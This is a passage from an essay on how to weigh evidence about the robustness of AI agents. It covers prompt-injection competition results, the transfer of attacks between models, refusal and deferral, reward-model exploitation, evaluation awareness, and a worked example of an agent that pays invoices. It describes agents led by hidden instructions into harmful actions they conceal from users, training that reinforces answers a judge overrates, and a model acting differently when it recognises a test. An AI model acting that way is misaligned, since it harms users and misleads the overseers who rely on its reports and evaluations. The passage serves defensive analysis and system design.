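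Anthropic gives the same warning about fixed tests and also tests its models against attackers that refine their methods. It says Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test, including the adaptive ones. These results are better evidence of progress than the fixed test alone.

Patching also requires someone to notice the attack. KataGo's losses are obvious to anyone watching, but most of the attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. Participants managed this 8,648 times. A user who reads only the reply would have nothing to report, so the developer might not learn that a patch was needed.

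Even a quick patch comes after the first successful attack. Patching works well if early failures do little harm, as when an agent mislabels some emails, but badly if one failure can empty a bank account.

### Watching for repeated attempts

Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. Monitoring should therefore help, because a company can block an account after a few suspicious requests. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task and risk detection with each attempt. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

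The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why the effect of limiting an attacker's attempts is hard to calculate. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The measured success rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts. Attacks must therefore have failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A limit of five attempts would protect the first kind of task very well but would hardly help with the second.

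Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though no user receives more than one suspicious message.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one, as happened between Go programs. The evidence from language models supports this only in part. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked against Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak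 open model therefore seems to be poor preparation for attacking a strong closed one.

An attacker can get around this by paying for an ordinary account with the strong model and testing attacks on their own tasks. The model's provider might notice, but the target company would see only the finished attack.

### Refusing and deferring

Unlike KataGo, which had to keep playing when its position became strange, a language model can refuse a request, but it has to recognise when it should. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, on 61 malicious coding requests, running each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time and helped with 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate but sensitive requests. It refused 85.7% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. These tests left out the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, but they also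 didn't include an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal.

A system can also hand a request to another model. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possibly dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in 23% of runs in the fixed injection test. Attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered (0.06% of the time for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1), so the older model didn't create a weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some benign requests, so users sometimes get a less capable model for harmless work.

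Referring decisions to a person is more promising, but only if the system refers the right ones. A rule that refers decisions when the system is unsure wouldn't have prevented KataGo's losses, because KataGo was usually confident until it was too late. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may likewise treat it as a normal part of its task. It is safer to base the rule on how much harm an action could do, so that a large payment needs approval however confident the agent is.

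The current evidence supports neither side completely. Capable models still fail against attackers who adapt, as Wang and Tseng and their colleagues would expect. But failure rates range from almost zero to more than half depending on the model, the setting and the safeguards, a much wider range than the Go results alone would suggest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training isn't enough and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions.

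### When one AI judges another

Developers often use one AI system to judge another. During training, for example, a reward model may score a language model's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This puts the judge in the position of the victim, because training can find and reinforce bad answers that the judge overrates. The language model doesn't need to intend to deceive. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR AI made this argument in 2023, when the ring attack was new.

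A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. A common training objective adds up the judge's scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the judge's score for it, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

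p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the judge scores every answer 0, except for one kind of bad answer that it wrongly scores 1. The starting model gives that answer once in 10,000 times, so someone who checked the judge on 1,000 of the model's answers, chosen at random, would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake. If β is 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model then gives it about 69% of the time. Raising the penalty β to 0.2 reduces that to about 1.5%, but a stronger penalty also limits what the model can learn from the judge's correct scores.

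A reward model used in training mostly lacks the usual advantages of a deployed system. It often stays fixed during a training run, it has to score every answer, and it normally receives a huge number of queries, so heavy querying can't serve as a warning sign. In these respects it resembles KataGo more than a public chatbot. But the developer controls both the reward model and the model being trained, so people can inspect the highest-scoring answers, stop training early or correct the reward model. A larger reward model wouldn't necessarily help, as the 2026 comparison of three reward models showed.

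The same problem affects tests of robustness, because an automated attacker may learn to fool the automated judge that decides whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. In the competition, ordinary code usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, while an AI judge, which is much easier to fool, decided whether the agent's reply concealed it.

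### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | The system does well in situations like those in the test | Situations that an attacker creates |
| Accurate probe | The information is present in the activations | Whether the system uses it, and where it is wrong |
| Passed consistency check | The system treats these equivalent cases alike | Whether it is wrong about all of them |
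| Failed adaptive attack | Attackers with this access, skill and budget didn't succeed | What better attackers could do |
| Successful adaptive attack | The system can fail in this way | How often real attackers would manage it |
| Formal guarantee | A stated property holds for every input that meets the assumptions | Every other property, and cases where the assumptions are false |

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they too cover only a sample of cases that researchers chose. A consistency check is more informative when the system fails it than when it passes. KataGo, for example, could pass one by misjudging a ring of stones the same way after every rotation of the board.

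How strongly failed attacks support trust in a system depends on how many were tried. If n independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, so 300 failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. This limit applies only to attacks of the same kind, and a new kind could succeed more often.

Test results are also less informative if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.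 Without such an estimate, a buyer can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

Formal guarantees are the only evidence in the table that covers attacks nobody has thought of. In cryptography, as Nasr and colleagues explain, a security property typically has to hold against every attacker within a stated limit on computation. Guarantees like this are much easier to prove for the ordinary code around a model than for the model itself. KataGo already has one, that it will never play an illegal move, but this doesn't stop it from losing rings, because the moves that lose them are legal.

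### An example: buying an agent to pay invoices

Suppose a wholesaler is considering an AI agent that would read and pay 20,000 supplier invoices a year, saving $60,000 in staff time. The vendor provides four results. The agent handles 99.5% of ordinary invoices correctly. A probe can tell the company's instructions from text in an invoice with 99% accuracy. In 1,000 tests, changing an invoice's layout never changed the payment. When professional testers adapted their attacks to the agent, 1% of their attempts produced a fraudulent payment.

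Based on the benchmark score, the company should expect about 100 ordinary mistakes a year, which would cost $5,000 to correct at $50 each. The layout test suggests that one type of careless error is less likely. The probe result shouldn't affect the decision, because it doesn't show that the agent refuses to act on instructions in an invoice.

The attack result requires more careful interpretation. If 20 hostile invoices arrive each year, 1% of them succeed and each success costs $20,000, the expected annual loss is $4,000, and the agent appears to be well worth using.

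But the 1% is an average over all the testers' attempts, and a criminal who finds a version that works will use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the most robust models in their competition, at least half worked a second time. If a criminal sends 50 invoices before anyone notices, and half of them work, the company loses $500,000, more than eight years of savings.

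The company can limit what a successful attack achieves. Asking the vendor for a lower attack success rate wouldn't solve the problem, because the next attacker might do better than the testers. For example, ordinary code outside the agent could release money only to bank accounts that an employee has confirmed by phone, and only up to the amount on a matching purchase order. The agent must not be able to change the confirmed accounts or the purchase orders. If staff make 500 calls a year at $20 each, the calls cost $10,000 and leave about $45,000 of the savings.

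An injected instruction could then still cause a payment, but only to a confirmed supplier and for no more than the company had agreed to pay. Some risks would remain, such as a bug in the code or a criminal who deceives the employee on the phone. The company should therefore log the agent's actions in addition to keeping the agent's own summaries, and require new adaptive tests after each update, since a new version may have new weaknesses.

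With these restrictions, the purchase is reasonable. If the vendor's product can't work within them, the company should let the agent prepare payments but have an employee check the account and amount before releasing each one.
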